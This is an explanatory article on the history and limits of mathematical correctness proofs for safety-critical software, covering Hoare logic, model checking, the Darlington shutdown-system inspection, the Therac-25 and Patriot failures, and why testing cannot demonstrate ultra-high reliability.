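# Correctness Proofs for Safety-Critical Software: Why Engineers Wanted Them and How Industry Received Them

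## What is a correctness proof for software?

A correctness proof for software is a mathematical argument that a program meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers. Testing checks the program's results on chosen inputs, whereas a proof is based on the program's text and can cover inputs that nobody will ever try. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have urged the use of such proofs, especially for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, such as flight controls and railway signals. Some railways and aircraft makers followed this advice, but most software companies did not.

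Correctness proofs belong to formal methods, a field of mathematically based techniques for specifying, building and checking software or hardware. Railway engineers have used formal methods for decades, and ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, treat them as a complement to ordinary software engineering. Formal verification, the part of the field concerned with proof, means showing by mathematical reasoning that a design or program meets its specification in every case the model covers. The specification is a precise written statement of what the system must do, and a program is correct or incorrect only relative to it.

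### Hoare's division program

The computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation on which much later work builds. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty years of Hoare's logic*, give its modern form, the Hoare triple:

{P} S {Q}

Here S is a program. P is the precondition, a statement about the variables before S starts, and Q is the postcondition, a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P holds when S starts, and S finishes, then Q holds at the end. An example is {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5}, where := stores the value on its right in the variable on its left. Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards from the postcondition. To find what must hold before x := x + 1 so that x = 5 holds after it, the rule replaces x with x + 1 in "x = 5", which gives x + 1 = 5, or x = 4.

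Hoare's worked example divides x by y, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. All the numbers are whole and none is negative. The program subtracts y from x for as long as it can and counts the subtractions:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

The postcondition is that x = q·y + r and r < y. Without the requirement that r < y, a program could set q to 0 and r to x, do no division, and still count as correct.

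With x = 17 and y = 5 the run looks like this:

| Passes completed | q | r | q·y + r | Is y ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 + 7 = 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 | no, stop |

The fourth column never changes. The equation x = q·y + r is an invariant, a statement that stays true while a loop or system runs. A loop invariant only has to be true at the start and end of every pass. Halfway through the first pass, when r has dropped to 12 and q is still 0, q·y + r equals 12 until the next instruction makes the equation true again.

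Running the loop on 17 and 5 tests only one case. The proof must show what a pass does to any numbers. Suppose x = q·y + r as a pass begins. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, and (q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + r = x, so the equation still holds. It also holds before the first pass, when q is 0 and r is x, so it holds after any number of passes. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, that is, when r < y, so both halves of the postcondition are then true. Hoare's fully formal version takes twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". The hard part is finding the invariant, and on a large program that can take far longer than checking it.

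When the program divides 17 by 0, the test 0 ≤ 17 is true, so it subtracts 0, which leaves r at 17, and raises q to 1. The test is still true, so the loop repeats forever, adding 1 to q each time. The invariant always holds, because q·0 + 17 is always 17. Hoare's theorem has no precondition that excludes this case, but it is still true because a triple concerns only runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged that the rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates.

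The name for what Hoare proved is partial correctness: if the program finishes, its result is right. Total correctness adds that it does finish. Apt and Olderog show the repair. The precondition becomes x ≥ 0 and y > 0, the invariant gains the facts that r ≥ 0 and y > 0, and the prover names a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall below zero. Here r itself will do. Each pass lowers it by at least 1, so the loop makes at most x passes. Filliâtre, in *Euclidean division*, wrote out this version for the verification tool Why3. A proof of this kind breaks down into proof obligations, single logical statements that someone or some program must prove:

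- the invariant holds before the first pass;
- each pass preserves it;
- the invariant and the end of the loop together imply the postcondition;
- r falls with each pass and never goes below zero.

The new precondition also shifts work onto whoever uses the routine, who must now make sure that y is not zero.

Much larger proofs have the same gap. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and on which all other programs depend). Under their theorem, the only legal output of a command to print "hello world" is "hello world" or one of several listed errors. A machine that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran the system and watched it print. The theorem is a safety property ("nothing bad happens"), while a guarantee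 that output eventually appears would be a liveness property ("something good happens"). A safety property in this sense need not concern physical safety.

### Four routes to a proof

Pencil and paper suffice for a two-line loop. For real programs engineers rely on tools, which differ in how much they do unaided.

A proof assistant is a program that helps people or AI systems build formal proofs and checks every step. Rocq, Isabelle and Lean are the best known. The checking has always been automatic, but finding a proof used to take experts months or years. AI agents now do most of that work. In the xv6 project, they wrote most of the roughly 1.6 million lines of Rocq for a 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, and the effort exposed 11 bugs in the kernel. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that verifying one layer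 of an encryption algorithm took about six months early in their project. By the end, an agent could formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The reviewers can skip the proofs, because Lean checks them, but they review the specification, the statement of the main theorems and the assumptions, because no proof assistant can check whether a theorem is the one they wanted.

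In refinement, developers start from an abstract specification and work towards a program in steps, proving that each version satisfies the one before. For division, the top level would specify only that some q and r satisfy the postcondition. The next level would use repeated subtraction, and a later one might replace that with a faster method, which requires one more proof that the results agree. The B method, which railway engineers use, works this way. The seL4 kernel has a comparable chain of proofs, from security properties through a specification and a design to the C code and, on some processors, the binary code. Tools can generate the proof obligations for each step and prove many of them, and for seL4 an automatic tool handles the last link, from C to binary. At the top of the chain, there is nothing more abstract to check the specification against. The seL4 project explains that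 its developers therefore still test code they have proved, to find out whether the specification matches what they meant.

In model checking, an automatic search takes the place of a written proof. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, then states a property, such as that two processes never enter a protected section at the same time. A tool searches all the states for a violation. If it finds one, it prints a counterexample, a run that leads to the fault, which engineers can use for debugging. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, whose work in the early 1980s founded the method, stress the value of these counterexamples in *Model Checking* (2009). The main obstacle is the number of states. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten components with ten states each can have ten billion. Compact ways of representing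 sets of states make it possible to check much larger systems, but they don't remove the limit. Building a faithful model is also difficult, as Sifakis said in an interview with Communications of the ACM. According to Brooker and Desai in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, engineers at Amazon's cloud division model-check designs and also compare logs from the running systems with the model, because a sound design can still have a faulty implementation.

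Static analysis means examining program text automatically, without running it. In its sound form it never overlooks an error of the kinds it covers, so a clean result proves that none can occur, but it can also raise false alarms. No mechanical method can decide for every program whether it will go wrong, so a sound tool approximates the program's behaviour and warns wherever the approximation leaves an error possible. If it records only that a variable v lies between 0 and 10, and the program divides by v − 5, it will warn of a division by zero even if v is never odd. If one operation in a hundred raises a false alarm, a program with 100,000 operations leaves a thousand warnings to check by hand. Specialised tools can do much better. According to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée took 80 minutes in 2003 to show that 132,000 lines of Airbus A340 flight-control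 code contained no run-time errors, with no false alarms. After four years of development, its successor for software that runs several tasks at once could analyse 1.6 million lines, but many alarms remained, according to *INS*, a page by the French research funding agency ANR. Static analysis also proves less than the other methods can. It rules out crashes and undefined operations such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. If Hoare's program returned q + 1 instead of q, an analyser looking for such errors would not detect the mistake.

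### Correct, reliable and safe

A system is correct if it meets its specification, reliable if it rarely fails in use, and safe if it does no harm. In everyday speech, people often use these words interchangeably, but much of the later dispute over proof depended on the differences between them.

A program can be proved correct and run reliably but still be unsafe if its specification rests on a wrong assumption. For example, the specification for a level crossing might require the barriers to start closing when a train passes a sensor 500 metres away, and to stay down until the train has gone. The barriers take 15 seconds to close, and a train travelling at 60 kilometres an hour takes 30 seconds to reach the road. After the railway upgrades the line, trains running at 160 kilometres an hour reach the road in about 11 seconds, before the barriers have closed. The proof still holds because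 the program still meets its specification, but the person who wrote the specification assumed slower trains.

The mismatch can also be in how a term is defined. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes an English breast-screening failure that came to light in 2018, in which women missed their final invitation. The official inquiry traced the failure to a difference between how the national service specifications expressed a woman's age and how the computer system defined it.

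Software can also be reliable or safe without being correct. Hoare's program with no precondition on y is not totally correct, but it will run reliably if no caller ever passes it a zero. A signalling system that holds every train at red fails its specification but causes no collisions. Brooker and Desai describe cloud systems that become congested after an overload and stay congested until somebody reduces the load, often because clients keep retrying requests that timed out. The safety and liveness properties that designers usually specify do not capture this behaviour, so a system can satisfy all of them and still be out of service.

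### What a proof takes for granted

Hoare's proof holds on a real machine only if the machine's arithmetic obeys the axioms in the proof, a condition that Hoare stated. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with a short factorial function (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), which they wrote in nearly identical form in Haskell and OCaml. They used each version to compute the factorial of 30. The Haskell version returned 265252859812191058636308480000000, which is correct. The OCaml version returned 458793068007522304, because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap round when they overflow. A proof about ideal whole numbers would apply to the Haskell function but would not apply to the OCaml one.

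The trusted base is everything a proof takes for granted. It includes the hardware, the compiler that turns program text into machine code, the proof checker and the model of the environment, except where a further proof covers one of them. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) identifies it as the main threat to the validity of any verification result. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the assumption that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. Over the years, seL4's developers have found small defects in every class of code that the proof leaves out.

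A project can shrink its trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reasoned about the bytes of the compiled xv6 kernel, so their proof covered the compiler's output, the assembly code and the start-up code. They still had to trust Rocq and their model of the machine, which is based on the standard formal description of the RISC-V processor. They found a bug in that description during the work. The wording of the theorem is also part of the trusted base. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, points out that a vacuous or misstated theorem will pass the checker and establish nothing.

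Regulators and standards bodies ask for more rigour when software failure would be more dangerous. An integrity level is a standard's grade of how rigorously developers must build software, set by the harm its failure could do. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 has four levels, from A, the least strict, to D. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, note that it recommends formal verification for C and D without strictly enforcing it. They add that aviation's development standards accept formal methods as part of mandatory certification. Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a system may enter service, based on evidence from its developer. Developers often present that evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the level crossing, an assurance case could include a proof that the program obeys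 the 500-metre rule, but it would also need evidence about how fast trains run on that line, which a proof about the program cannot provide.

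## How did proof become a demand on engineers?

Alan Turing described how to prove a program correct in June 1949, twenty years before Hoare's paper. In a talk at Cambridge, *Checking a Large Routine*, he proposed that the programmer write down assertions about the states the machine can reach. A second person could then check the assertions one by one, and if they all held, the routine was correct. Turing also wanted the checker to verify that the process "comes to an end", which Hoare's rules did not cover. Almost nobody took up the idea. According to Bowen's slides *Formal Methods: Whence and Whither?*, the Dutch computer scientist Aad van Wijngaarden attended the meeting, but his attendance had no known influence on later work, and others had to rediscover the method in the 1960s.

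In the early 1960s John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, argued that programmers should prove that a program meets its specification instead of debugging it, and have a computer check the proof. In 1966 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur showed how to attach statements about the variables to chosen points in a program. Robert Floyd did much the same with flowcharts in 1967. In his method, each arrow on the chart has a statement attached, and the prover shows for each box that if the statement on the arrow going in is true, so is the statement on the arrow coming out.

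Hoare came to the subject from a different problem, how to define a programming language. At a conference in Baden, near Vienna, in 1964, McCarthy defined a small language with an abstract interpreter, a mathematical procedure that takes a program and a starting state and computes the final state. Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, recall that Hoare was uneasy about all the proposals made there, because a definition has to leave some things open, such as features that depend on the particular machine. Axioms can leave these open because they state what a programmer may rely on, and any machine that satisfies them is acceptable.

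Proof might have remained a matter for specialists if large software projects had been going well. In 1968 NATO sponsored a conference on software engineering at Garmisch-Partenkirchen in Germany, which became famous for its diagnosis of a "software crisis". At a second conference, in Rome in 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs but not their absence. In a 1972 lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, he argued that programmers should develop a program and its proof together, so that the requirements of the proof shape the program, because writing the program first and proving it afterwards only adds to their work.

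### Security agencies paid for the tools

The first organisations to invest heavily in program proof were worried about spies. In the 1960s computers began to serve several users at once, which was called time-sharing, so one user's secret data could sit in the same memory as another user's program. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces how this led the US military to want proof. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that the most sensitive code in such a system must be "certified as error free for all possible inputs and timing", though he still expected tests to provide that assurance.

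Experience soon gave reasons to distrust tests. "Tiger teams", which the military asked to break into its own systems, seemed to succeed every time, even after expensive repairs. Major Roger Schell of the US Air Force concluded that even a failed break-in would not prove much, since the team might have lacked skill or imagination. A panel that Schell commissioned reported in 1972 that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely keep data of different secrecy levels on one machine. The panel recommended putting all the security functions into a small kernel and using program proof to help show that the kernel was correct.

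Proof suited this problem unusually well, partly because the core of the specification was short: nobody may read a file above their clearance, and no program may copy secret data into a less secret file. Testing was also less adequate here than for accidental failures, because attackers deliberately look for cases that nobody tested.

Even so, progress was slow. SRI International, a research institute in California, began work in 1973 on a "Provably Secure Operating System" and produced a 400-page specification. Its 1980 report suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California at Los Angeles verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and never finished. One project that did finish, an encryption program of just over 4,000 lines, became a benchmark for productivity, at two to six verified lines per working day. The pool of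 specialists probably numbered fewer than 200 people. The US government nevertheless took theorem provers seriously enough to put some under export control as auxiliary military equipment.

Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (2002), a sceptical review of a later history by MacKenzie, points out that the agency's money arrived just as the usual research funds were running out. That seems right, and it had a lasting effect. When safety regulators began to ask about proof in the 1980s, there were tools and trained people, but hardly any finished examples.

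### Two fatal faults

By then engineers were using computers to fly aircraft, control railway signals, shut down reactors and set the dose in cancer treatment, all jobs in which a mistake could kill. American Scientist (2002) describes a much earlier scare, in which a newly commissioned air-defence computer in North America mistook the rising moon for a volley of Soviet missiles. But MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, found no well-documented case of a computer-related accidental death before 1978.

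The best-known deaths involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a tungsten target and evened out the result with a beam flattener. The flattener weakens the beam so much that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the current that electron treatment does. Because of a software error, one way of entering the data switched the machine from X-rays to electrons but left the current at the X-ray level. The full beam then reached the patient without passing through the target or flattener, and the screen showed no sign of the problem. MacKenzie attributes two deaths in 1986 to the fault. A third patient died of complications from an overdose but already had terminal cancer.

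The machine needed an invariant: whenever the current is at the X-ray level, the target is in the beam. If somebody had thought to write this down, an attempt to prove it should have failed and exposed the error. The proof would have been harder than Hoare's because the error lay in how two tasks, data entry and treatment monitoring, worked together.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an arithmetic error caused an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia to fail to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a warehouse and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, so its times were 0.0001% too small. An upgrade for use against fast missiles included a more accurate conversion, but the programmers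 left out the call to it in one place. As a result, parts of the tracking calculation used slightly different times, and the gap grew for as long as the system stayed on. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, during which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place.

The Army already knew about this fault. It had warned users about "very long run times", but officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose a target. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

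### How many people had software killed?

These two incidents were vivid arguments for proof, but they cannot show how common such faults were. MacKenzie, a sociologist, tried to count the accidental deaths involving computers up to the end of 1992. He searched every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann published readers' reports of computer failures, and looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each apparent case. He counted any programmable electronic device as a computer, including robots and pacemakers, and included deaths in which the computer was causally important even if nothing had malfunctioned. He kept most doubtful cases, with a warning about the quality of the evidence.

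| Main computer-related cause | Deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fault or disturbance | 48 | Radio interference with a warship's missile defences |
| Software error | 30 | Therac-25 (2), Patriot (28) |
| Human-computer interaction | 988 plus "tens" | Airliner crashes, mistaken shootings, robots striking workers |
| Too little information | 9 | Electrocutions, an ambulance delay |

The deaths total 1,075 plus the "tens", which MacKenzie gives as 1,100, give or take 1,000. Stricter definitions could reduce this to about 100, and allowing for unreported deaths could roughly double it. For comparison, traffic accidents killed 4,274 people in the United Kingdom in 1992 alone.

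Software errors account for under 3% of these deaths, but a few events strongly affect that percentage. Three disasters classified under human-computer interaction account for 816 of the deaths: an airliner crash in Antarctica in 1979, the Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983 and the Iranian airliner that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. Without them, the software share rises to about 12%. The software deaths are also concentrated, with 28 of the 30 in a single warehouse.

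The reporting is also uneven, because the newsletter drew mainly on the English-language press, which covers air crashes well but deaths on factory floors badly. A broken part often survives a crash, but a software error leaves no physical trace, so MacKenzie suspected that software errors were underreported and that some of the "interaction" cases involved undetected ones. MacKenzie also had no figures for how much people used these systems, so the count does not give a rate of risk.

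The deaths in two cases would have occurred even if the programs involved had been proved to meet their specifications. At a hospital in North Staffordshire, England, staff planning a type of radiotherapy had always corrected the dose by hand for the distance between the machine and the patient's skin. In 1982 the hospital brought in planning software that already made the correction. Staff didn't realise this and kept making it by hand, so about 1,000 patients received too little radiation over nine years. Investigators estimated that the resulting deaths numbered in the tens. Near Strasbourg in 1992, 87 people died when an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain. Investigators thought it likely that the pilots had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed both as two-digit numbers.

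So the record up to 1992 gave only modest support to the case for proof. Proof could have prevented a kind of accident that had certainly happened, but most known deaths had other causes. MacKenzie offers a good reply for supporters of proof. Software was full of errors yet had caused few deaths, almost certainly because designers did not trust it. They kept it out of the most critical functions or backed it up with hardware interlocks, devices that physically block a dangerous action. The Therac-25 relied on software for protection that an earlier model had also built into its hardware. If other designers did the same, past deaths would be a poor guide to future ones. But anything that persuades engineers to trust software, including proof, may also persuade them to remove the interlocks.

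### The first official demands

In 1986 the UK government's Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development called for mathematical proof of software whose failure could kill more than ten people. Software that controls an airliner or a reactor plainly meets that threshold. Software for a radiotherapy machine is harder to place, because the machine harms patients one at a time. The council could only make recommendations, and some years passed before the Ministry of Defence put a comparable requirement in its Standard 00-55.

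A Canadian regulator that could keep a power station closed went further. The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Darlington was the first station in Canada where software alone determined when to trigger them. One system had about 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other 13,000 lines of Pascal, with another 6,000 lines of assembly code across the two. For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed most of the main participants two years after the dispute ended. The station's owner, Ontario Hydro, had expected the computers to save about a million Canadian dollars.

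The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle in 1982. By 1987 it had found discrepancies in the documents and could not tell whether the software did what it should. It hired David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his warnings about software in critical systems. Parnas concluded that nobody could properly review the code as it stood and recommended restructuring it. Ontario Hydro and the developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, refused, arguing that the code had run well in tests and that rewriting it could introduce new errors.

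In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Asmis, who once headed the division that approved such software, explains the regulator's side. Nuclear engineers already had to describe accidents in equations and show mathematically that the plant would withstand them. They could also rely on physical continuity. If a containment building survives a test at 1.15 times its design pressure, it will hold at every lower pressure. Software that works at two tested points may still fail between them, and one wrong character can completely change how a program behaves. Duplicating the program doesn't help, because each copy contains the same error.

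In January 1989, to break the deadlock, Parnas proposed inspecting the existing code mathematically. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the steps. One team rewrote the requirements as tables that gave each output for every combination of conditions. A second team used the code to produce a table for each subprogram, eliminating intermediate variables so that the outputs depended only on the inputs and earlier values. A third team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference. The results then went to a walkthrough with the regulator.

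An invented example shows what such a comparison can reveal. Suppose the system must trip when pressure p reaches 10, reset at 9 or below, and otherwise stay as it was, but the programmer has typed > instead of ≥:

| Trip signal | Required | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| On | p ≥ 10 | p > 10 |
| Unchanged | 9 < p < 10 | 9 < p ≤ 10 |
| Off | p ≤ 9 | p ≤ 9 |

The tables disagree only when p is exactly 10. A tester would have to pick that value to notice the difference, but anyone comparing the tables line by line will see it.

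The teams did nearly all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel for the tables. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a retired member of the verification team, shows a routine with 34 executable lines that needed about 21 pages of tables. Kelly worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. Wassyng, hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders. Inspection of the first system began in August 1989, and in February 1990 the regulator licensed the station to run at full power.

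Estimates of what the verification cost vary widely. In their survey, Craigen and colleagues report that it took 35 person-years and a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers, or about C$4 million. Kelly estimates $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. The lower figure comes from multiplying 60 by 60 by 52 by 100, which appears to represent 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. That would be about 90 ordinary working years, far more than the survey's 35. The survey's figure seems more reliable because it is based on interviews with the people in charge, while Kelly's is a rough calculation on a slide.

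The delay probably cost more than the work. The survey estimates that the delay lasted at least two or three months and perhaps a year, with interest of C$20 million a month, for a total between C$40 million and C$240 million. The software may not have caused all of it, because Parnas noted that Darlington also had trouble with vibration and bearings.

Participants still disagreed about what the spending had achieved. Parnas told the survey that the review had found a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan, who led the requirements work, valued the precise specification but thought the proofs added little beyond convincing the regulator. Rick Hohendorf, who was in charge of the tables for the code, found them useful because they forced people outside the development group to read it closely. Kelly, the harshest critic, said a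 fortune had been spent "with no increase in safety" on a process that ignored the compiler, the timing and the small operating-system kernel. Another consultant, Nancy Leveson, also had the code analysed by working backwards from possible hazards. That analysis found no error that could cause a hazard, but it led to 42 changes.

If Parnas is right about the major error, Kelly's verdict is too strong. But it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the mathematics and how much from dozens of capable people reading 26,000 lines with unusual care. The mathematics did give them a definite way to tell when they had finished, and the regulator accepted it after two years of refusing everything else. *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, by Parnas, Asmis and Madey, later recommended the same systematic comparison of programs with engineering specifications for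 safety-critical software in general.

The regulator granted the licence on the condition that Ontario Hydro redesign the software, which it judged acceptable for the time being but unsuitable in the longer term. Any change to the existing code would have meant repeating the whole inspection. Wassyng and colleagues conclude that verifying software after it is finished is far harder than it needs to be, much as Dijkstra had warned. For the replacement, the engineers wrote both the requirements and the design as tables, then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design. The regulator had followed the new method from the start and no longer had to review everything. Once the work was complete, it picked a part that the developers could not have predicted and had them walk through it.

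## Why can testing not show that software is safe enough?

The best argument for proof is that the most dangerous systems must fail so rarely that no practicable test could confirm that they do. Dijkstra's remark that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is not enough on its own, because flight software with bugs can still be safe enough if it fails rarely, and engineers routinely estimate failure rates from tests.

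### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure arose. Assuming that aircraft systems cause a tenth of accidents, past records implied about four such accidents in every ten million flight hours. Regulators set a target of less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the target equally among them gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

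The 100 is a round assumption, so the result is rough, but it isn't absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Current US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps the values that engineers derived for Concorde, on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

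Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can easily measure the rate for a single part by running a hundred of them for six weeks, which gives about 100,000 hours of testing.

Software has no comparable figure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) told manufacturers that its numerical methods did not directly apply to software, because it was not feasible to assess how many errors remained after development and testing. DO-178A, the aviation software standard of the time, set no error rate either. Its committee had looked at ways of estimating one and found none that it could trust. Developers instead follow a prescribed process, which is stricter where failure would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini criticized regulators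 for requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can demonstrate it, accepting other evidence that is insufficient.

### 342,000 years of testing

A program can have a failure rate even though it should always do the same thing given the same input in the same state. The randomness comes from its inputs, which arrive in an unpredictable order and occasionally trigger a fault. If each input has the same small chance of triggering one, failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and the probability that the program runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT).

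A tester who wants 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is below λ needs it to run without failure for so long that a program with failure rate λ would do so only one time in twenty. The probability that such a program survives a run of length T is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
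|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

If the program fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/λ hours in all. If programmers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and the tester must start counting failure-free hours from zero again.

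The calculation also assumes that each kind of input is as common in testing as in real use, and that the tester notices every wrong output. The first assumption can easily be wrong. Tests that restarted a Patriot battery every few hours would not have shown how large its clock error could become after 100 hours of continuous running.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the same case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

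Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the record of past failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program is after the latest repair, so that nobody has to test the final version from scratch. They applied one to data from six programs. In one of these, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

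Testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If the error were catastrophic, a single fault of this kind would produce a failure rate more than twenty times the limit of one in a billion hours.

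Computing power has since weakened part of the argument. If 1,000 machines could each simulate flight a thousand times faster than real time, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the procedure for judging the outputs is correct. A flight-control program that takes in ten inputs a second would produce about 10¹⁴ outputs to judge in three billion hours. The simulated weather, sensors and pilots would also have to be realistic in events so rare that few records exist. A proof also depends on a model of the environment, so it has the same weakness.

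Testing can show that software meets less demanding targets. A reactor's protection system acts only when something has gone wrong, so engineers measure its reliability per demand rather than per hour. By the same rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, and a computer can generate that many. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Long test times are therefore an argument for proof only when software must almost never fail. Designers can sometimes avoid needing such software. Under draft British nuclear guidelines from 1991, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000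 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have a separate safety system.

### What is a clean test record worth?

A confidence level is not quite what a regulator would like to know, which is how likely this particular program is to fail. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that probability with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. To represent an observer with almost no prior knowledge, they treated all failure rates as equally likely at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is

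t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this starting point was rather unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a program was written. They therefore worked out what an observer must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program had a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had already put that chance at 46% before the test, so nearly all the confidence had to come from something other than the test.

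This seems to me­re arithmetic, but it changes what supporters of proof have to show.

 

### Several programs instead of one

Some engineers hoped to reach very high reliability by combining programs of modest reliability. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority result. The Airbus A310 used two versions to control its wing slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between the versions turned the lights red.

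Butler and Finelli show why the idea is attractive. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. A tester could confirm this in about five weeks at one run per second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail on the same run only about three times in 10¹² runs, or about once in 100 million hours. But if they tend to fail on the same inputs, the calculation does not hold, and the chance of a system failure in any one hour could be as high as 1%.

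In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to determine from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

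Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

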